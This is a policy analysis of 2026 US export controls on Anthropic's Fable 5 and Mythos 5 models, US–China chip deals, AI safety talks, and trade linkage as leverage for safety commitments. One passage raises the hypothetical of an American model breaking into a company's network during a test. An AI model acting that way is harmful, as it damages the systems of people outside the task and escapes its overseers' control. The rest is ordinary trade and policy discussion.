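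At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

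Anthropic later tested the reported method on other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software weaknesses. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied people only an ability they could get elsewhere.

### Is using a model an export?

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The government doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

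The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation fits a worldwide order poorly, because such an order also covers users unrelated to those services, such as Canadian hospitals and British banks.

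More fundamentally, a foreigner's use of a chatbot may not count as an export at all. The user sends a question to a server and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule excluded merely potential access to a technology from the "releases" that the law controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

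The government can argue that extensive use of a model transfers some of its technology, because a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers. Some answers might also count as technology themselves. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. He considers the legal basis plausible. However, this argument works best for particular dangerous answers, and the order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as drafting a letter.

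Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### The British request and the terms of withdrawal

The shutdown came just before a G7 summit in Evian, France. The British government lobbied the White House over the weekend to restore access for British users, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Telegraph quoted a source close to Trump who gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. British officials reportedly denied the account, so the details of the request remain uncertain, though DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports both the request and its rejection as fact.

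City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* noted that American officials expected to lift the ban for everyone or for no one. It cites reports that they had wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. In Evian, Lutnick and representatives of several countries discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*.

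Lutnick eased the order in stages. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5. All the organisations that regained access then were American. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the letter of 30 June, Anthropic's commitments were to find and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

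Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The company also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this expanded existing cooperation.

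No public evidence shows that Washington asked any country for a trade concession in exchange for access to the models. The known terms of the withdrawal bind only Anthropic, and they all concern security. The ban also cut off Americans, which would not have been necessary to put pressure on Britain. On the day of the second letter, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff over digital services taxes, but he did not offer access in exchange for dropping the taxes. Britain regained access to Fable 5 without dropping its tax.

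The order did give Washington leverage over developers. The executive order of 2 June had made government review of new models voluntary, but ten days later companies learned what could happen if they ignored an official's request. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with the government, which OpenAI called a short-term step.

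### Security gained, trust lost

Licence conditions have produced changes that years of appeals to partners might not have. G42 cut its ties with Chinese suppliers, Malaysia began to check where chips go, and Anthropic strengthened a safeguard within weeks. Partners accepted security rules because they wanted the technology, so Washington did not have to threaten them with penalties on unrelated goods. For chips, the link between trade and security is also more than a bargaining tactic, because the sale itself creates the risk of leaks.

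French President Emmanuel Macron responded to the June order by saying that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged countries to "build out and diversify", as Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". It also strengthened British ministers' case for their country's existing £500 million fund for domestic AI developers.

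Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary during the Snowden affair of 2013, compares the damage to the fallout from those leaks, which revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries, and European distrust of American technology companies outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry counts 46 countries publicly funding some 135 projects to build their own AI. Many of these projects predate June 2026, so the order can explain only why governments now pursue them more urgently. He also argues that the order undermined the administration's export programme, since a country has little reason to buy a full American stack if it may lose the best part without notice.

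Alternatives to American technology are hard to build. Europe has less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, against 75 percent for the United States, according to figures from the German economist Clemens Fuest cited by DW. The EU is helping to fund large computing centres to reduce its dependence, but they will probably run on American-designed chips. Threats to withhold chips should therefore remain largely effective over the next few years.

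Models are easier to replace than chips. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the American ones, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. A bank that loses Fable 5 can switch to a weaker model within days or weeks, so withholding a model gives Washington much less leverage than withholding chips. Each cutoff also encourages more customers to prepare for a switch. If they move to open-weight models, nobody can withdraw those models after a dangerous flaw is discovered.

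Europe has some leverage of its own. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and German firms supply essential parts for those machines. Calcara and Meyers argue that Europe struggles to use such assets together because member states guard their powers over export controls. They expect "asymmetric leverage and ad hoc bargaining" unless the two sides cooperate in a more orderly way.

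Withholding models harms AI safety more visibly than withholding chips. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the UK institute did not get access to a new Anthropic model in September.

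Rasser proposes a US agency with legal powers to review the security of advanced models and choose a remedy that fits the problem, with a path toward mutual recognition of reviews among allies. Published rules would take away some of Washington's freedom to bargain, but partners would accept its security conditions more readily if they expected compliance to secure their access. British users lost Fable 5 three days after its release, even though the UK institute had helped test its safeguards before launch.

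## Chip controls and AI safety in US–China talks

The United States has used access to chips to make partners such as Malaysia help keep those chips out of China. American officials used to say that they would not negotiate the controls with China itself. When Chinese officials asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to relax them in August 2023, she refused, saying "we don't negotiate on matters of national security". Less than two years later, her successor described a chip licence as part of a trade deal.

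### The H20 and the magnets

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, keeping its computing power just within the limits the Biden administration had set. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that the H20 also needed an export licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock it could no longer sell.

That same month China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which gave it leverage of its own. Rare earths are metals used in the motors of cars, drones and missiles, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week.

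The two governments agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May, but Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back rare-earth magnets and restricted sales of chip-design software in response. Both sides eased these measures after talks in London in June. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government would license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the next day that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip that the Americans had used in Geneva and London, though he had told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths.

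Officials rarely state linkage this plainly. Their statements may still overstate the link, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person a few days before the announcement. An official who had approved a sale to please Nvidia would also have had reason to present it as a concession made in exchange for magnets.

### A share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales in China of Nvidia's H20 chip and a comparable AMD chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

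The main legal objection to the payment of 15 percent of revenue is that the Constitution bans taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corporation* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port. The 15 percent payment has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application.

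The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay. It could also argue that factories in Taiwan make these chips, so chips shipped directly from there to China are not exported from any American state. No court has had an easy opportunity to rule, because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences.

Payments to the US Treasury also raise a policy objection. They do not reduce the danger that export controls are meant to prevent, and they give the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

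The arrangement raised little money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. H20 sales totaled about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

### The affiliates rule

The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. A listed company could often avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. If two listed companies owned 30 and 20 percent of a third, the rule covered it too.

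China responded on 9 October by extending its rare-earth controls to five more elements and to some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Trump then threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip makers. Beijing described a smaller concession, a one-year suspension of the October rules, and kept its April licensing system. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. Although this was formally a package deal, each government was mostly giving up a measure it had introduced within the previous five weeks.

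The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the one-year suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no diplomatic reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the truce, which also expires in January. The two-month extension keeps the rule available as a threat when Trump and Xi next meet, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

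During the suspension, unlisted subsidiaries can keep buying chipmaking equipment, parts and other goods that need a licence only when the customer is listed. The suspension matters less for the most advanced AI chips, which need a licence for China whoever the buyer is.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. American regulators measure a chip by its "total processing performance", which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H200 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,400, so the new concession allowed the sale of a chip more than six times as powerful by this measure.

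A January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, and limits China to half the volume that American customers buy. The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff under Section 232, the national security law, when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

Routing the chips through the United States helps with the constitutional problem, because the government may tax imports but not exports. But chips that stay in the country for uses such as American data centres are exempt. In practice, the tariff therefore applies to chips because they are meant for export, and a court might treat it as an export tax.

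Shortly after the announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026 at about $27,000 each. Filling those orders would have brought in about $54 billion in sales and roughly $13.5 billion for the US government. Beijing let in far fewer, approving a first batch of several hundred thousand in January. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not moving in September. In November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

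The H200 decision is harder to classify than the H20 licences. Trump said he had told Xi about it and Xi had responded positively, but Trump named nothing China would do in return. The decision may have been a gesture to protect the truce, a success for Nvidia's lobbyists, or both.

### The safety talks

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks before these chip deals. For a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch, according to Brookings. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

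The talks resumed under Trump. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" about how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Domino Theory reported. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework. But the governments signed nothing on AI there, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technology competition in either side's official account.

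In a post before the next summit, in Washington in September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said that negotiators should separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and that the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to discuss slowing the development of advanced AI. Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying China would not join one.

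At the summit, the two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, matches the American account on both points. Each side described the channel in a single sentence and did not define an incident. It is unclear, for instance, whether the United States would have to report an American model that broke into a company's network during a test, or only an attack that reached China.

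Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI and that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Other reports quote him as saying "joint guardrails". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

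Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without a human. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Under the wording Bessent described, an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds might count as involved.

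### Tied together or side by side?

Officials openly tied chip controls to trade in 2025. They have not tied AI safety to either, at least in public.

| Step | Relation to the trade talks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licences, July 2025 | Tied | Lutnick and Bessent said so |
| Suspension of the affiliates rule, November 2025 | Tied | Part of the truce agreed in Busan |
| H200 sales, December 2025 | Unclear | Trump told Xi but named no concession in return |
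| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Side by side | Announced with tariff plans, with no stated condition |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Kept apart | Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition |

The September announcements presented the two tracks together. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes a White House fact sheet that lists the AI dialogue and incident channel, better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal, and continuing work on rare-earth shortages. The fact sheet doesn't make any item conditional on another. Putting them in one document makes a summit look productive, and it probably gives both governments more reason to keep each part from collapsing.

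The same people also handle both subjects. The White House *Fact Sheet* on the May 2025 Geneva talks named Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the American trade negotiators, and the administration also chose Bessent to lead its delegation to the AI dialogue. He could link chips, tariffs and safety in a private conversation that leaves no record.

Trade has also affected how strictly Washington enforces its controls. In November 2026 Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If Trump was right, the truce gave China more time without a written concession. The Commerce and Justice departments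 replied in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

Chinese observers have a different worry about linkage. According to a column by Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with CCTV warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. Scholars at Tsinghua University also see a contradiction between Washington's interest in shared risks and its expanding export controls. An American request to restrict a dangerous model might look to them much like a request to stop competing.

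### The rule on remote use

A Chinese company can avoid the limits on chip exports by renting time on chips in Malaysia and training its model there, without importing the chips. Megaspeed provided this kind of service from data centres in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department released a rule against it on 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main provisions:

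- Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. Data centres that share work as a single system count together.
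- Data centres that already sell this much to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies that operate there.

At about 15,800 per chip, the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. That is enough to run a chatbot for many customers, but developers use far more chips to train a leading model. A Chinese company could still try to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, since the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group.

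The rule tightens US control over rented chips. It also removes most of the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, including the legal classification for controlling the weights of AI models.

Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This means the department of a leading trade negotiator with China helped write the control. Treasury's involvement did not soften the rule, and the rule's timing suggests the administration was not holding back all new controls to protect the summit. But the deadline for existing data centres falls in mid-February 2027, after the Miami summit, so the administration can grant or refuse their licences as the trade talks develop.

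### What Congress could take off the table

The president has been able to bargain with chip controls because Congress left most decisions about them to the executive branch. Several bills would take back some of that authority.

The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would support the November rule in court, but it would not by itself stop a president from licensing the rentals. Other proposals would have the Commerce Department track advanced chips, or would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

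Two kinds of bill would change the bargaining. One would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, so a deal would need the acceptance of legislators as well as the president. The other would ban sales directly, as in the SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced days before the H200 announcement. It would have required the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy.

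Suppose Beijing offers to ship more magnets if it can buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At present, Trump could accept without Congress. If Congress banned the sales, he could not, and Chinese negotiators would know that holding out for the chips would gain them nothing. The ban would shrink what Putnam calls the American "win-set", the range of deals that could win approval at home. This would help a negotiator who wants to refuse the chip sales, but make a deal harder for one who wants to trade.

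China would keep its leverage under a ban, because Beijing could still withhold rare earths and demand something else for them, such as lower tariffs or a longer suspension of the affiliates rule. The United States would also lose a bargaining tool, because it can trade a control for a concession only if the president can lift that control.

These limits depend on the details of the bill. If it lets the president waive a ban for national security reasons, he could still offer the chips in trade talks, though with additional paperwork. Trump could also veto a strict bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In early December 2026, members of Congress were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, which presidents find harder to veto, and were seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval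 to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

### What chips can buy

Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Other supporters of chip sales value the easing of trade tensions. The H20 licences and the suspension of the affiliates rule accompanied promises of rare earths that American factories badly needed, and a trade war between the two countries would also hurt people in many others.

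So far, though, China's concessions have mostly been suspensions that it can end. The White House was still discussing rare-earth shortages with Beijing in September 2026, and the Shenzhen meeting did not settle the matter. China may also have learned in spring 2025 that withholding magnets brings results. Its controls that October were far broader, although the affiliates rule had given it a reason to retaliate.

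Nobody has publicly tested whether China would make safety commitments in exchange for chips. A Council on Foreign Relations article lists looser chip controls as one of three ways to overcome Beijing's unwillingness to negotiate seriously, but it recommends targeted dialogue and "maximum pressure". It argues that China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, and that chip sales help it do so. It also argues that the United States would be making a permanent concession in return for a promise it could not verify.

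The argument is strongest for chips that China wants and cannot make. It is weaker for the H200, which Beijing has been reluctant to let its companies buy. China will not concede much, on safety or other issues, in exchange for chips it hardly values.

Keeping the American lead may be too slow a way to pressure Beijing, given the risks, if the pressure works only once Beijing gives up hope of catching up. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but its best open-weight models are only months behind the American ones. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect more controls to speed up China's efforts to supply itself, and the small number of H200 orders is consistent with that prediction.

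Beijing may also want some safety measures for its own sake. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party would fear an uncontrollable AI system as a threat to its rule, and would worry most about one from an American company under pressure to release it. If so, Washington would be making concessions for cooperation on that danger that it could have had without them. Thorbecke wants the safety talks kept entirely separate from economic competition, and the think tank warned both sides against using them to complain about chips and copied models.

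Sales to China also add to partners' fears that Washington will bargain away controls it asked them to enforce. Since November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia have needed an American licence for advanced chips, as Chinese buyers do for the H200. Congress wants to press the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to Chinese chipmakers. Dutch and Japanese ministers will probably ask whether the next summit might reopen that market to American companies.

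## Using trade terms to secure AI safety commitments

Canada gave up a tax within two days because it feared for its trade with the United States. In principle, a similar fear could lead a government to keep a promise to test its AI models or to stop a dangerous training run. Economists have studied this use of trade since the 1990s, mainly for environmental and labour standards, and governments have tried it for both.

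Before a safety agreement is signed, governments can encourage countries to join by reserving low tariffs for those that do. Afterwards, they can withdraw the low rates from a country that breaks the agreement. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, follows the economist Giovanni Maggi in distinguishing both uses of trade from ordinary package deals.

### When a promise holds

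No world government can fine a state for breaking an agreement, so the agreement lasts only while each side does better by keeping it. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, states this condition for tariffs and environmental taxes. Let *g* be what a government gains in the period when it breaks its promise, and *v* what cooperation is worth to it in each later period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. It keeps the promise if

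*g* ≤ *v* · δ/(1 − δ)

The fraction is the sum of δ, δ², δ³ and so on, so it covers all future periods. If δ is 0.5, the sum is 1, and the government compares *g* directly with *v*. The values below are again in arbitrary units.

| Agreement | Gain from breaking it | Future cooperation lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 3 | 6 | Holds, with 3 to spare |
| Safety alone | 5 | 3 | Fails |
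| Both, linked | 8 | 9 | Holds, with 1 to spare |

The safety promise fails on its own because skipping a test could give a country's developers a valuable lead, while much of the benefit of keeping the promise goes to foreigners. Trade agreements have more deterrence than they need to enforce their own terms. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, calls this surplus "slack enforcement power". Linking the two agreements lets countries use it to enforce the safety promise.

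The trade agreement has to be valuable enough to sustain both promises. If its future value falls from 6 to 4, it still holds on its own, because the government gains only 3 by breaking it. If it is linked to the safety promise, it collapses, because the government gains 8 by breaking both and loses only 7. The government's patience, δ, matters in the same way. The trade agreement survives on its own if δ is at least 0.33, but the linked agreement needs about 0.47. Between those two values, adding the safety promise destroys a trade agreement that would otherwise have lasted. Above 0.625, the safety promise holds without being linked to trade.

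Negotiators can reduce this danger by asking for a smaller safety commitment, which is less tempting to break. The governments in Limão's model adjust both policies in this way, so linking never leaves them worse off overall. Real treaties are harder to adjust, and a new government may care less about the future than the one that signed.

The model also assumes that at the end of every period each government sees what the other did, and that punishment lasts forever. A government that decides to cheat therefore breaks every linked promise at once, since it will lose everything anyway. The two countries in the model are alike, unlike the United States and Malaysia.

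Linking two agreements does not help if both are equally weak. If cheating on each one gains a country 5 but loses it cooperation worth 3, cheating on both gains it 10 and loses it 6, so both agreements still fail. A safety agreement therefore needs to be linked to one where cheating loses a country more than it gains. Trade is the obvious candidate because a country can withhold low tariffs from a cheat while keeping them for everyone else.

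Using that spare deterrence may weaken cooperation on trade. Limão finds that when the two subjects are independent, linkage strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the other, producing, for example, stricter environmental rules but higher tariffs, which consumers pay. Linkage can strengthen both when cheating on one makes cheating on the other less attractive, so that breaking both promises might gain 7 instead of 8. In Limão's model this requires harm that crosses borders, governments that care a lot about it, and weak lobbies for industries that compete with imports. AI risks do cross borders, but the other two conditions look doubtful in Washington at present. Steel tariffs and model tests also have little to do with each other, so chips are more promising to link with safety.

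Linking trade to AI safety can also let countries retaliate over trade by suspending their safety commitments. Limão notes that Ecuador won permission to ignore some of its intellectual property obligations to the EU in retaliation for European policy on bananas. Under a similar rule for AI, a country with a grievance about steel could stop testing its models, and people in third countries would share the risk. The US–UK technology deal already makes AI cooperation depend on trade in this way.

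A one-way clause would avoid the problem. A country that broke a safety promise would lose its trade benefits, but a trade breach would never release anyone from a safety promise. In the example above, deterrence would not weaken. A country that breaks only the trade promise gains 3 and loses 6, and one that breaks both still gains 8 and loses 9.

### Clubs that charge outsiders a tariff

A country that never signs an AI safety agreement can't violate it, but still benefits when others make their models safer, while its own developers can move faster. Climate agreements have the same free-rider problem. To address it, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015, whose members would adopt a common carbon price and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

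Suppose that joining a similar club for AI would cost a country a net 4 units a year, and that each member's tariff would cost it 0.8 units a year if it stayed out. The country would stay out of a club of three, whose tariffs would cost it 2.4, but join a club of six, whose tariffs would cost it 4.8. Its joining would then raise the cost of staying out for the next country. The founders have to accept the rules before the club is big enough to attract others, and if a large member leaves, other members may leave too.

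The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But chemical companies had found affordable substitutes, so joining cost little. If a safety rule stopped an AI developer from training a new model, the developer could not make up the months it lost.

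In a model by Conconi and Carlo Perroni, making trade cooperation conditional on environmental cooperation helps most when the environmental stakes are small compared with the value of trade. When compliance is expensive and outsiders gain little from free-riding, the condition can backfire by making it attractive to stay out of both agreements. By this reasoning, trade benefits could be fairly effective at supporting a duty to test AI models, since testing costs little compared with a country's exports. They would be much less effective at supporting a long pause in AI development.

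### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would supervise developers, and the organization would check whether each country's laws met a common minimum standard and whether its regulators could enforce them. Small countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

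The plan would work through market access. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries. One possible standard would require licences for three things:

- developing and deploying models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk;
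- companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to account for their chips and report when customers train leading models.

Sanctions usually fail when every government hopes that another will bear the cost of imposing them. To avoid this, Trager and colleagues propose making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Members would then enforce the restrictions by default. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stricter version needs more political will at the start, and that if a few key markets left, others could follow in turn.

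Trager and colleagues borrow the design from aviation, shipping and banking. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, and ports can detain ships from countries that fail maritime audits. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is good evidence that the lists change laws, but weaker evidence that they reduce money laundering, which is hard to measure.

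AI would be harder to certify than aircraft. Inspectors can identify an aircraft's country of registration, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified chatbot helped design it. A uniform tariff like the one Nordhaus proposed would avoid the need to trace AI through supply chains.

A larger obstacle is that most of the leading developers are American, and the current US government opposes foreign rules for them. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban goods made with models their own companies want to use, which might hurt members more than the United States. Certification is more realistic as a way for the United States and its allies to set terms for others, or as a plan for a later administration.

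Mutual recognition of test results would offer countries a reward instead of a penalty. A developer that passed a test in one member country could sell in all of them without repeating it. Trager and colleagues describe such a system run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. Its testing bodies review one another's work, and members may not demand duplicate tests. China similarly recognizes foreign flight crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum. The US trade agreement with Indonesia makes Indonesia accept American procedures for goods but sets no such minimum. Safety institutes do not certify models, so they would first need an agreed pass mark.

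### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In its resolution on AI and trade of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*, the European Parliament asks the Commission to work toward "a global minimum floor of protections against the most serious risks". A smaller coalition of like-minded countries would go further and faster. Parliament also wants the Commission to combine common safety standards with practical help, including joint investment in computing power and testing facilities.

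The resolution also calls for all future EU digital trade agreements to include terms on cooperation between regulators on AI, preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act, and give independent researchers access to source code and algorithms. These access terms are nearly the opposite of an American source-code clause. The European Parliament also wants a working group on AI at the WTO.

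The resolution proposes no import ban and no penalty for a country that breaks a safety promise, so it does not amount to enforcement by linkage. It does not bind the Commission either. Parliament has some leverage because it could refuse its consent to a trade agreement that lacked the terms it wants. But it warns against premature regulation and wants better market access for European industry, so it may not be willing to give up a valuable agreement over an AI clause.

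*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing a coalition that would restrict research contributing to the most advanced AI. If a country or group broke the limits, members would first respond with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The plan starts with transparency measures and builds up to the full agreement in stages. In terms of the model, members would be less tempted to break the early promises while they learn whether they can trust one another.

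In an April 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Antonio Calcara raises the possibility of a club of the EU, the United States and other democracies. It would focus on industrial policy and economic security, not safety tests. Calcara considers a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for now.

### The record of labour and environmental clauses

Trade agreements have included promises on labour and the environment for decades, but many of these promises have no legal force. Conconi describes a comparison of 14 EU and 14 US agreements in which the EU agreements contained almost four times as many commitments on subjects outside the WTO's remit, though many of those commitments were unenforceable. In a larger survey of 279 agreements, more than a third had at least some enforceable commitments on such subjects. Clauses on investment and intellectual property,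 which matter to multinational companies, are usually enforceable, while those on labour and the environment usually are not. An AI safety clause could easily be unenforceable too, because few exporters would lobby for penalties.

Specific clauses in trade agreements can still work. Abman, Lundberg and Ruta found that clauses to protect forests or biodiversity fully offset the extra deforestation that followed similar agreements without them.

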